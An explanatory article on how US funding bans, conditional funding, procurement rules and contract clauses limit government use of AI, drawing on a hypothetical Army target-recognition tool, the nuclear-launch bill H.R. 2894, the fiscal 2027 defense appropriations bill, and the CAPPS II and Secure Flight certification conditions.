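# Funding bans, procurement rules and contract clauses as limits on government use of AI

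## How spending and buying decisions limit what a government does with AI

A government can limit its own use of artificial intelligence (AI) through its spending and buying decisions, without passing a law about AI. Legislators can refuse to pay for a use (a funding prohibition) or release the money only after a test, a report or somebody's approval (conditional funding). Legislators and agencies can restrict which products officials may buy and from whom (a procurement requirement). The people who negotiate a purchase can also write limits into the contract. These tools are especially important in the United States, where the military buys much of its AI from private companies and few statutes govern how the military may use it.

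Suppose the US Army wants a target-recognition tool that scans drone video and marks whatever looks like an enemy vehicle, so that a soldier can decide whether to fire. A small defense firm offers to build it on a large AI model licensed from another company. The tool must go through authorization, appropriation, contract award, delivery and use, and someone can attach a limit at each stage.

### One act for policy, another for money

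Congress deals with the tool twice. An authorization act sets up or continues programs and sets policy for them; for the military this is the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). An appropriations act lets agencies spend money from the Treasury, usually for one fiscal year. (Some authorization laws do provide money directly, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains, but those mostly pay for entitlement programs. The NDAA does not.)

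The Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury, but it does not require a separate authorization. In *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service report, Saturno (2023) traces the separation to complaints in the House in 1835 that policy disputes were delaying appropriations bills. The House wrote the separation into its rules in 1837, and the Senate followed in 1850.

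Congress can first limit the tool in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). It could set up the program and, in the same section, require a soldier to confirm every target or order the Army to report the tool's errors each year. Such a provision can be permanent or have an expiry date. The NDAA does not provide money for the program, though, and Congress may later fund it at less than the authorized amount, or not at all.

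The bill that provides the money is structured differently. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft for fiscal 2027, lists a purpose and a sum for each account, such as $56,052,343,000 for the pay and related costs of active-duty soldiers. The total is about $1.07 trillion, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. In a bill that large, the target-recognition tool would probably be funded through a research or procurement account without being named. Congress can still single it out with a rider, a sentence in the act that bars some use of the money or sets conditions on it.

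Congress also works on the authorization and appropriations acts on separate schedules. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the fiscal 2027 NDAA passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The Senate's draft of the appropriations bill is dated mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year it covers.

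The rules of both chambers discourage putting policy in appropriations bills, but Congress does it anyway, and Saturno notes that such provisions have the same legal force as any other statute. If an authorization act and an appropriations act conflict and no reading can reconcile them, the later one governs. Congress could therefore use the NDAA to order the Army to build the tool, then stop the work with a rider some months later. It can also deny money for something that another law requires an agency to do. If Congress funds a program that it never authorized, the Army can generally go ahead, because the appropriation "carries its own authorization", in the words of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

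### Money only for its stated purpose

Once the Army has its money, the U.S. Code also limits what it can spend it on. Appropriations "shall be applied only to the objects for which the appropriations were made". *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff 2020) traces this rule to 1797, when Congress paid to finish two frigates that leading members of the House did not want manned and sent to sea. One of them warned that the president might take the money to sail them from another military account, so Congress required each sum to be spent only on its stated object, which separated paying for a weapon from paying for its use. Congress made the rule permanent in 1809.

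The rule is less strict than it sounds. Appropriations rarely list every expense, and GAO allows an unlisted one if it meets three conditions: it is reasonably related to something the agency has authority to do, no law prohibits it, and no other appropriation covers it more specifically. On the first condition, GAO and the courts largely defer to the agency, requiring only that its judgment be reasonable, not that the expense be the best way to do the job.

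For AI this has a practical consequence. The Army's operating account for fiscal 2020 held roughly $39.5 billion for expenses "necessary for the operation and maintenance of the Army". A subscription to a target-recognition tool could plausibly come out of an account like that without any member of Congress having voted on it, or heard of it. Silence in the money bill works as permission. A Congress that wants to stop a use has to write the prohibition down, and it then takes effect through the second part of the test. (Officials who spend in defiance of it also break the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not made available.)

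The Army also cannot restore the program's funding from another account unless a statute authorizes the transfer. It can move money between programs within the same account much more freely, unless Congress has prohibited that.

### Award, delivery and use

Once the Army has funding, it still has to make the purchase. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for federal contracts. The secretary of defense and the heads of the General Services Administration and NASA issue it jointly. Under the FAR's *Part 1* (2026), it applies to every acquisition that the rules do not expressly exclude. The FAR provides standard clauses and a procedure for disputes, and agencies add their own supplements.

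In June 2026 OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three sets of proposed rules that would rewrite the federal procurement rulebook. By then, many agencies had put the new terms into their contracts through formal deviations from the old text, according to the law-firm guide *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*.

Congress can limit which tools the Army may choose through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the 2019 act in effect shut the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE out of government systems, and that the 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to draw up security standards for AI and apply them to its contractors. Either a ban or a security standard could affect the company behind the underlying model, even though the Army never deals with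 that company directly.

The Army may also avoid the FAR by using an Other Transaction (OT) agreement, whose terms are mostly negotiated by the two sides. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes the parties as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed such agreements in 1989, for research by the Pentagon's advanced projects agency, and later extended them to prototypes and production. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for programs on the department's software acquisition track, which might well include a target-recognition tool.

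If the prototype works, the Army can go on to production without a new competition, provided it awarded the prototype competitively. It can use either another OT agreement or a FAR contract. Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, ten planned to switch to FAR contracts, which officials said gave them a better view of costs. OT agreements are exempt from many competition and pricing laws, though ethics and national security rules still apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes losing bidders' routes to protest as fewer and more scattered than under standard contracts.

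The type of agreement affects how a supplier can enforce any limit in it. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that a contractor under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) who objects to something the government does must typically keep performing the contract and claim money afterwards. The statute behind that process does not apply to other transaction (OT) agreements, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

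Both sides can also limit the tool's use at delivery. The Army can refuse to accept the tool until it passes a test. The supplier can deliver software that declines certain requests, or keep the model on its own servers and monitor how soldiers use it. The company that made the underlying model has a harder time imposing limits because its agreement is with the defense firm. Tillipman observes that the rights and restrictions in such chains are spread across several contracts, so the developer's own deal with the government, if it has one, may not determine how the model is used in the field.

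Once soldiers have the tool, they must use it in line with their orders, the law and Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Congress can set further limits when the Army requests the next year's funding.

### Whom each tool binds

Congress writes funding prohibitions, which usually begin "none of the funds" and bind the officials who would spend the money. If a rider to an appropriations act barred the Army from using the act's money to fire on targets that no soldier had confirmed, the Army could no longer pay for such strikes with that money. The targeting software would still be legal, and its maker could sell it to an ally. Other federal money might still be available for the strikes, unless the ban's wording covered it. Congress can also put such a ban in an authorization act or any other law, so readers can't tell from an act's name whether a provision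 is a funding ban.

Conditional funding binds the same officials but lets them spend the money once a condition is met. Congress might give the Army money to develop a tool at once but hold back the money for fielding it until it passes a field trial. Using the tool remains lawful throughout. The strength of the limit depends on the condition. If the law requires only a report, even a report full of bad news satisfies it, and the Army may then field the tool.

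Procurement requirements can come from Congress, the White House, the officials who issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) or a single agency. They bind contracting officers and, through them, any firm that wants the contract. They have much less effect on software that the government writes for itself, or on how soldiers use a product that the Army bought in line with the rules.

A contract clause comes from a negotiation, or from a template that one side insists on, and it binds only the parties who signed. A use restriction bars the government customer from certain uses, while an "any lawful use" clause lets the government do whatever the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. If the defense firm got the Army to promise never to use the tool on crowds, the promise would not bind the Navy under a separate contract or stop the Army from buying a rival product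 without that restriction. Tillipman calls the growing reliance on such terms "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for matters like domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, because nobody debates the terms in public and the parties can rewrite them. She has a strong case, but contract terms can also influence people they don't legally bind. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* notes that the Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and that its demands on suppliers can become de facto rules beyond the military.

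A statute that forbids a use outright differs from all four because it applies no matter which account paid for the system, who supplied it or what the contract allowed. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a committee text that would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Congress can also extend this type of ban to private parties and attach penalties. But such bans are hard to pass. Members of both parties sought the same nuclear ban in 2023, and three years later it was still a committee proposal.

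### Why so much rests on these tools in the case of AI

The Pentagon gets its most capable AI models from companies that also sell them to other customers. In July 2025 it announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype other transaction (OT) agreement. With each purchase of this kind, the buyer and seller can settle what the model may do, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this issue in early 2026.

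Statutes have so far done little to limit the Pentagon's use of AI. The 2026 NDAA contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, but according to Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, many of them push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and others call for committees, frameworks and notices to Congress. One section requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. It sets no performance thresholds, the framework is not due until June 2027, and the duty to assess every major system covers only those with at least 500 users a year. The Army could try out the target-recognition tool with a few hundred soldiers without triggering that duty. Directive 3000.09 addresses autonomous weapons, but it is a department policy that the department can revise. Congress could turn it into law but had not done so by July 2026.

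How well riders, purchasing rules and contracts limit a government's use of AI therefore depends largely on what their text forbids, who can enforce them and how long they last. A ban on "autonomous" targeting may not cover a tool that only recommends targets to a soldier, even if the soldier approves each one in two seconds. A limit that only the Army can enforce against itself is weaker than one that an auditor, a court or the supplier can act on. A rider usually covers one year's money, a clause normally ends with its contract, and a statute lasts until Congress repeals it or it expires.

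## Funding prohibitions and what "none of the funds" forbids

The practical effect of a funding prohibition depends on how the drafters describe the money, years, action and system it covers, and the exceptions to it. Two or three words can create or close a large loophole.

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (H.R. 2894) was introduced in the U.S. House in April 2023 by Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck, but never became law. Section 4 would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapon system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch.

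### The parts of section 4

The section covers funds "authorized to be appropriated or otherwise made available for any fiscal year". This phrase includes nearly all federal money, whether Congress provides it in a yearly act, a one-time law or some other way, and it sets no end date. The section also names no department, which matters for nuclear weapons because the Energy Department builds and maintains the warheads, and Congress funds that work in a different bill from the Pentagon's.

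Under H.R. 2894, nobody may "obligate" or "expend" this money for the forbidden purpose. An agency obligates money when it commits to pay, usually by signing a contract, and expends it when it pays. A ban on both stops new contracts and payments under old ones.

The forbidden action is "to use" the weapon. The Air Force could therefore still research, test, buy and install an autonomous launch system. It would break the law only by switching the system on for one of the two purposes.

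The bill defines the systems it covers using the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system in Directive 3000.09, as it stands on the day the bill becomes law, so the Pentagon could not narrow the ban later by rewriting the directive. But the definition covers only weapons that can select and engage targets once activated. It would probably not cover software that warned the president of incoming missiles or recommended a launch.

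A separate, much broader part of the bill declares that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. That part is only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that is not legally binding.

Section 4 has no exceptions, such as a waiver, an emergency clause or a reporting duty that could replace compliance. The ban would have changed little at the time, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which the bill's findings cite, to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. A later administration can drop such a promise in its own review, which it could not do with a statute.

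### Which money, and for which years

Most funding prohibitions cover much less money than H.R. 2894 would. The fiscal 2027 defense appropriations bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), H.R. 9495, contains dozens of them, on subjects from anchor chains to drag shows. The drafters described the money in several ways:

| Wording in H.R. 9495 | What the money may not pay for | Money it covers |
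|---|---|---|
| "in this Act" | Nuclear-armed missile interceptors | Only money from the fiscal 2027 act |
| "by this or prior Acts" | Retiring C-40 transport aircraft | Also what remains from earlier acts |
| "in this Act, or any subsequent Act" | American flags that do not meet domestic-sourcing rules | Also later defense appropriations acts, but not earlier ones |
| "by this or any other Act" | Fitting a different engine to the F-35 fighter | Money from any act |
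| "from any source during the current fiscal year" | New off-base buildings for defense research centers | Everything available to the department that year |

If Congress wrote that none of the funds "made available by this Act" may pay for the target-recognition tool, the Army could still look for money from earlier acts to buy it. Procurement funds often last three years. H.R. 9495 itself would take back $45 million from an Army procurement account whose 2026 money lasts into 2028, and the rider would not apply to whatever remained in that account.

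The Army could also use money from outside the yearly acts. In 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon a large one-time sum through a budget law, Public Law 119-21. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that almost a year later the department had committed only half of it. A ban on funds from "this Act" would not cover any of that money. Drafters can cover it by naming the other law, as H.R. 9495 does in a provision that blocks certain transfers for construction projects.

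The wording of a ban also affects whether officials who run short of money can shift funds to buy an AI tool. H.R. 9495 would let the defense secretary move up to $3 billion between accounts, but not for any item that Congress has denied. Officials could argue that a vague ban was not a denial, which would be hard to argue if the ban clearly covered buying the tool.

### Buying, building and using

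The reach of a funding ban can depend more on its verbs than on which money it covers. H.R. 9495's proposed ban on nuclear-armed interceptors covers "research, development, test, evaluation, procurement or deployment", so the Pentagon could not legally spend the act's money even on a design study. A proposed amendment by Representative Valerie Foushee, posted by the House Rules Committee, would similarly bar the Pentagon from spending money to "procure, develop, deploy, operate, or make available for use" certain AI surveillance systems.

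H.R. 2894's single verb looks weak next to these lists. If the Air Force may build and install an autonomous launch system, only an official's respect for a spending law would prevent a launch, and that respect would be tested when a launch was already being considered. A ban on buying or deploying the system would take effect years earlier, when auditors and congressional committees still had time to notice a contract.

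Banning only use has advantages, though. A ban on research could stop the Pentagon from studying how a rival's automated launch system might fail, or from testing its own command software for dangerous behavior. It would also require deciding which research counts, since early warning and communications rely on much of the same software. A ban on use avoids those disputes and is probably easier to agree on. As a middle course, Congress could allow research and testing but bar deployment.

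Drafters can also prohibit the steps that lead up to an action. The ban on retiring C-40 aircraft also covers preparing to retire them and putting them in storage. The ban on bringing Guantánamo detainees into the United States also covers assisting in a transfer. If H.R. 2894 had barred money to "use or prepare to use" an autonomous launch system, installing one would have been much harder to defend.

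### Three hard cases for the Army's tool

A rider could impose a purchase ban, forbidding the Army to buy the target-recognition tool with the act's money. It could instead impose a use ban, forbidding the Army to spend that money on firing at targets that the tool has picked and no soldier has confirmed.

In one case, the Army bought a permanent license last year, so the purchase ban comes too late to stop the sale. The use ban still applies, because the soldiers' pay, the drone's fuel and the electricity for the servers all come from this year's accounts. An Army lawyer might argue that the rider covers only the extra cost of using the tool, and that the soldiers and the drone would have been deployed anyway. On that reading, the ban would hardly ever apply to software, because each additional use costs almost nothing. Congress can settle the point by barring funds for the strike itself,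 as the use ban here does, rather than for "the cost of" the tool.

In another case, an ally lends the tool for free, so the purchase ban again does not apply. If American soldiers run the software, the use ban still applies. But if the ally runs it on its own servers, with its own staff, and sends the Army only a list of coordinates, a rider against "operating" the tool would not apply, because the Army is not operating it. A rider against firing on unconfirmed targets would still cover the strike, because the Army pays for it.

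A funding ban may not cover gifts to the government. H.R. 9495 would let the defense secretary accept money, property and services from foreign governments for the program that arms Ukraine, and credit the money to a Pentagon operating account. A ban on funds "appropriated by this Act" might not cover that money, because Congress did not appropriate it in the usual way. A ban on funds "appropriated or otherwise made available" is more likely to cover it. Neither ban covers donated software, because software is not funds.

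The last case is software that the Army's own programmers write and run on computers it already owns. No supplier sends a bill, but the Army still spends public money on the programmers' salaries. This spending is hard to prove in practice because nobody keeps a separate account for the twenty minutes a sergeant spends running the program.

H.R. 9495 shows one way to deal with this. It would bar paying the salary of any official who "approves or implements" a transfer of Pentagon programs to agencies not covered by the bill. A similar rider for the tool would withhold the pay of any officer who approved its use on unconfirmed targets, so no one would need to work out what the software cost to run. But the rule would be harsh on an officer who approved a strike under fire, and Congress might well hesitate to write it.

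### Exceptions

An exemption can remove most of the effect of even a broad ban. H.R. 9495 would bar money for any computer network that does not block pornography, but it exempts law enforcement and "any activity necessary for the national defense, including intelligence activities". Such an exemption is especially broad in a defense bill. If Congress copied it into a rider on the target-recognition tool, the Army could claim it for almost every strike.

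Other exceptions are much tighter. The same bill would forbid the Pentagon to do business with Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter. The defense secretary could waive the ban only for a vital national security interest, and only after certifying three things, including that Russian forces have withdrawn from Ukraine. The Pentagon's inspector general would then have to review any deal made under the waiver.

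Drafters can also override a waiver that another law allows. H.R. 9495 would provide $5.25 billion for computing hardware and related equipment on the Pentagon's premises. It would forbid spending any of this money on certain semiconductors restricted by an earlier defense law, even if officials have waived that restriction.

### Compared with a direct ban

Congress could instead forbid the use itself, without mentioning money. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee took this approach in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, finished on June 10, 2026, which would ban AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

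A funding prohibition stops a department from paying for an action but, unlike a direct ban, leaves its authority to act in place. If the prohibition covers all available money, the result is usually the same, since a department can do very little without spending. The two differ in cases like the borrowed tool, which a direct ban would cover. They also differ when a rider lapses with its act, because the department can then resume the use without asking Congress for new authority.

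A funding prohibition can carry stronger penalties than a direct ban on a department's conduct, because violating it can also violate the Antideficiency Act. The agency must then report the violation to the president and Congress, and can suspend or dismiss the official responsible. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. A direct ban has no such reporting requirement or penalties unless Congress adds them, so if the Army broke one by using a forbidden tool, no particular official would have to report it or answer for it.

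Both funding bans and direct bans can be temporary or permanent. H.R. 2894 is a funding ban with no end date, and Congress could pass a direct ban that expires after two years.

The form of the ban also does not determine how much it covers. On launch decisions, the Senate draft is broader than H.R. 2894 because it covers any AI that decides on a launch, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. On targeting, it is narrower. H.R. 2894 would also bar the use of autonomous weapons to select nuclear targets, while the Senate draft has no ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed one in a separate bill in June.

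Congress can also follow a direct ban with a funding ban in the same section. This seems the better design for the most dangerous uses, because the direct ban covers free and donated software and the funding ban makes the Antideficiency Act apply.

### Why legislators choose the funding form

Under House Rule XXI, any member can object to a provision in a general appropriations bill that changes existing law, and a successful objection removes the provision. House precedents allow a "limitation", which only withholds some of the bill's own money from a purpose. The reasoning is that the House need not fund everything the law allows, so it may also decline to fund a part. A limitation may not cover money from other acts, give officials new duties, or require them to make judgments that the law does not already require. The Senate has a similar rule against amendments that add general legislation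 to appropriations bills.

This helps explain why so many riders begin "none of the funds made available by this Act". If a member tried to add a direct ban on the target-recognition tool from the House floor, an objection would probably defeat it, but the member could offer a limitation instead. To turn H.R. 2894 into one, its sponsors would have had to replace "any fiscal year" with "this Act". Even then, an opponent could have objected that officials would have to judge whether human control was "meaningful", which existing law did not require them to do.

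The rule restrains committee leaders less than ordinary members. The House can waive it in the resolution that sets the terms of debate, and the waiver often protects the committee's text but not floor amendments. H.R. 9495 contains many provisions that go beyond a limitation, including one that would amend three titles of the U.S. Code to rename the Department of Defense the Department of War.

Committee jurisdiction is another reason. The appropriations committees control the money, while the armed services committees control most military policy. A member of an appropriations committee who wants to restrict a weapon can write a rider into the committee's own bill, but a permanent ban falls to the armed services committees. H.R. 2894 is a bill about money, but the House sent it to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees rather than the appropriators because it would set policy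 for all years and provide no money.

Some appropriators work through the NDAA anyway. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, introduced the bill on which the Senate Armed Services Committee based most of its AI provisions. The committee's Republican majority accepted their text into the draft NDAA two days later. Coons and Reed did not need a rider because they had the support of the committee in charge of the policy.

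Most single-subject bills die in committee. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a nearly identical May 2023 version of the nuclear bill as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Congress has a stronger reason to pass the defense appropriations bill, because without it or a stopgap the Pentagon loses its authority to spend on most activities. Members therefore attach their causes to it as riders. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment from Ken Calvert, who drafted the bill, against spending on diversity programs and critical race theory, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). But riders are also easy to trade away when House and Senate negotiators settle the final text, because few members will vote down a trillion-dollar bill over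 the loss of one sentence about AI.

The Constitution gives Congress another reason to use a funding ban, especially for nuclear weapons. Presidents have long argued that Congress may not direct military operations because that power belongs to the commander in chief. The Constitution's text more clearly supports Congress's power over money. H.R. 9495 addresses this concern in a provision that would move responsibility for Mexico from one military command to another. The provision ends by disclaiming any limit on the president's authority to direct operations. Still, presidents have also objected to funding bans, including those on moving detainees out of Guantánamo.

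### What is law and what is not

Both fiscal 2027 defense appropriations bills were still proposals in mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) had a subcommittee draft by June 9. The full committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on June 24, as Ripon Advance reported, and two days later the bill was placed on the list of those awaiting a House vote. LegiScan's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) still showed that placement as the latest action at the start of September. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on November 16, together with four other spending bills, and marked the defense text as a draft for its members to amend.

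None of the 161 general provisions in H.R. 9495, where riders normally go, bars the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy for a particular purpose. Several would instead encourage their use. One would let the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, also spend its research money on buying and operating equipment, once the department has given Congress a spending plan and waited 15 days. Another would cut the bill's total by $1 billion because the drafters expect savings from AI and modernized business processes. A third would require all the department's software to have a government-owned interface, separate from the vendor's own code, which would make suppliers easier to replace but would not restrict what the software does.

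Riders that never mention AI can still limit it. H.R. 9495 would bar the National Security Agency from using the act's money to target Americans under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which is meant for foreigners abroad. The ban would apply equally to an analyst and to an AI system that picks targets on the agency's behalf. Such a rider also avoids the problem of defining AI.

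Congress has enacted at least one funding ban on a system that many people would now call AI. The defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004 denied money to Terrorism Information Awareness, a Pentagon program to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorist plots. The ban covered money from "this or any other Act" but exempted foreign-intelligence tools that lawmakers described in a classified annex. For autonomous weapons, H.R. 2894 proposed a funding ban but died, and the Senate's draft NDAA provision proposed a direct ban that was still pending when the committee finished its draft.

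## Money released only after a test, a report or a vote

Conditional funding, which releases money only after a test, a report or a vote, suits legislators who doubt that an AI system works but do not want to cancel it. The risk is that the agency produces the required document and collects the money without changing anything.

### From a notice to a veto

The weakest condition is notice to a committee. *H. R. 2555*, Congress's homeland security appropriations act for fiscal 2004, required the secretary of homeland security to notify the appropriations committees at least three full business days before announcing a grant of $1 million or more. The committees could object in that time, but the department could still announce the grant. A similar rule for the Army's target-recognition tool would only require the Army to send one letter.

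Congress can add some pressure by withholding money until a report arrives, often money that officials want for something else. This is a good way to get documents, but it rarely stops a program. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would withhold 15 percent of the Air Force secretary's travel money until the service delivers an overdue plan for maintaining its Minuteman III missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. The withholding would not affect the missiles' deployment. The *Consolidated Appropriations Act 2008* withheld $15 million of the roughly $97 million for the homeland security secretary's office until the secretary certified that the department had revised its guidance on dealing with GAO.

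A condition can stop a program if it withholds the program's own money and requires someone to certify the system before the agency deploys it. Congress might forbid the Army to spend anything on fielding the target-recognition tool until an official certifies that it mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in a thousand for a military one. If the tool failed the test, the Army could not field it. It matters a lot who certifies the tool, because the Army secretary, who asked for it, has reasons to be lenient that GAO does not.

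A committee vote is, in theory, the strongest of the three conditions, because members can refuse for any reason. *109th Congress Public Law 90*, the homeland security appropriations act for fiscal 2006, withheld money for the next production phase of an identity card for transport workers until the appropriations committees had heard the results of the prototype and agreed "that the program should move forward".

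In the United States, though, such a vote has little legal force. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that Congress cannot keep a veto of this kind and can bind the executive branch only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2006*, President George W. Bush (2005) therefore said he would read the card provision, and every other demand for committee approval in the act, as requiring only notice. An agency may still wait for the committee's approval, since the same members write its next budget. But certification by someone outside the agency is probably the strongest condition with legal force that Congress can set.

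### Eight conditions for CAPPS II

Congress tried outside certification on a system for screening airline passengers, and kept at it for more than six years.

In the late 1990s airlines began using a computer program, now known as CAPPS I, to select passengers for extra screening by comparing each reservation with a set of traits. They also checked names against terrorist watch lists. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and required computer-assisted screening of all passengers. TSA began work on CAPPS II, which the government would run itself. It would use government and private databases to verify each passenger's identity and assign a level of risk.

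H.R. 2555 barred the use of money from "this or previous appropriations Acts" to deploy CAPPS II "on other than a test basis" until GAO had reported that the system met eight conditions. TSA could continue testing, but it could not use the passenger data it gathered for the tests to delay anyone or keep them off a flight. The ban did not cover money from later acts, so Congress had to renew it.

On the day he signed the act, Bush objected that Congress could not let GAO, its own agent, block a program that the executive branch was carrying out. Bush (2003), in *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2004*, wrote that he would treat the section as "advisory", again citing *Chadha*. The comparison is open to doubt, because Congress had no duty to fund CAPPS II and GAO was arguably only reporting facts on which the funding depended. But the president's argument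 is stronger for the conditions that called for judgment, such as whether safeguards were "sufficient".

In February 2004, GAO published its first review, *Aviation Security*. InternetNews' *Airline Screening Program Gets Failing Marks* reported that TSA had met one condition, the creation of an internal oversight board, but had not fully addressed the other seven. In August the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, cancelled CAPPS II. GAO later attributed the decision to "a variety of delays and challenges", so the funding condition cannot have been the only cause. But under that condition, TSA could have launched the system only by acting against a failing report from Congress's auditor, with the president's reading of the law as its only justification.

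### Ten conditions for Secure Flight

TSA replaced CAPPS II with Secure Flight, a program in which the agency, instead of the airlines, would compare passengers' names with the government's watch lists. In *108th Congress Public Law 334*, the appropriations act for fiscal 2005, Congress applied the CAPPS II conditions to Secure Flight and any "follow on/successor programs", and added two more, on cost estimates and on states with unusual air-travel needs. Bush called this version of the conditions advisory too, in his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2005* (2004).

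GAO judged the ten conditions several times:

| Condition | March 2005 | Among the five unmet in January 2009? | April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers can appeal and correct errors | Under way | No | Met |
| Database errors will not cause many false matches | Under way | No | Met |
| TSA has stress-tested the search tools and shown that they are accurate | Under way | Yes | Met |
| An internal board oversees development | Addressed | No | Met |
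| Safeguards reduce the chances of abuse | Under way | Yes | Met |
| Security measures keep out hackers | Under way | Yes | Met |
| Policies provide for oversight of the system's use | Under way | No | Met |
| The technical design raises no specific privacy concerns | Under way | Yes | Met |
| The system accommodates states with unusual air-travel needs | Under way | No | Met |
| Cost estimates and program plans are appropriate | Under way | Yes | Conditionally met |

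In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005), "under way" meant only that TSA had shown evidence of having begun. TSA hoped to start operating with real passengers that August, but it had not designed the procedures for its stress tests. In June 2006 GAO found that TSA had made none of the improvements GAO had recommended fifteen months earlier, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006).

The 2004 and 2005 acts made deployment depend on GAO alone. Under the 2006 act, the secretary of homeland security first had to certify that TSA, part of the secretary's own department, had met all ten conditions. GAO then had to report within 90 days, and again later if necessary.

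The secretary certified all ten conditions on September 24, 2008, but GAO told the committees' staff on January 7, 2009 that TSA had generally not achieved five of them, as *Aviation Security* (2009) recounts. The stress test is the clearest example. TSA's own plans called for pushing the system beyond its limits to see where it failed, but nobody had done this when the department certified the condition. Officials had instead checked that the system could handle the expected peak load, and their performance tests had covered only four of fourteen requirements, each in isolation.

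TSA then ran the missing tests. By late January GAO counted six conditions as met, three as conditionally met and one as unmet, and considered that enough to begin operations (GAO 2010). The same month, with four conditions not fully met, TSA began screening passengers on a limited number of one airline's domestic flights. By then GAO described the secretary's certification as the legal requirement for launch, and its own job as reviewing the program until TSA had met all ten conditions. TSA met the ninth condition in April 2009 and the tenth in April 2010.

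The system TSA launched was much narrower than CAPPS II. It compared passengers' names and dates of birth with the watch lists, and did not try to estimate how dangerous unlisted passengers might be. Airlines had to collect full names and birth dates, because a 2004 test had indicated that birth dates would reduce false matches. A traveler whom the government had cleared after a mistaken match could enter a number when booking to avoid another.

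Two outright bans that Congress put beside the ten conditions probably explain much of this narrowing better than the conditions do. The 2005 act prohibited spending its money, or earlier money, to "develop or test algorithms assigning risk to passengers" who were not on a watch list. TSA was still considering using commercial data in March 2005, but the 2006 act barred funds for this use, except for the airlines' own reservation records.

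### The paperwork objection

Critics of conditions like these argue that an agency learns to satisfy the reviewer instead of fixing the system, and that the reviewer ends up assessing documents. In 2009, the advocacy group Papers, Please! made a version of this charge in *GAO moves the goalposts to "approve" Secure Flight*, which accused GAO of defining the conditions very differently from what Congress had meant.

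GAO's scale gives the charge some support because it tested for good management. GAO rated a condition "generally achieved" if TSA had completed the key activities related to it in line with federal guidelines and best practices. Congress had required "a system of due process" through which passengers could appeal, and GAO accepted the department's existing complaints office as meeting this requirement. GAO later found that appeals there took about 276 days on average in fiscal 2011 through 2013. The office did not set a goal for appeals until fiscal 2014, when it chose 92 days.

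The accuracy condition has a similar history. A contractor tested Secure Flight on an invented watch list and passenger list. The system missed some of the matches that the contractor had found, because the contractor allowed for wider differences in birth dates than the system was designed to accept. TSA's intelligence officials decided that the missed records posed no unacceptable risk and that a wider range would produce too many false alarms. GAO accepted this but urged TSA to keep checking the results. TSA set up a review board, which met 51 times between March 2010 and August 2013. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) nevertheless found that the program had no measure of how often its matching went wrong.

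The stress tests suggest the opposite. If the law had required only the secretary's signature, the department could have launched in the fall of 2008 by relying on tests it had not performed. It ran them because GAO, which had access to the test plans, compared them with what TSA had done. The condition was specific enough for GAO to find that it had not been met, and the committees were waiting for GAO's finding. Conditions such as "sufficient operational safeguards" gave GAO much less to check against.

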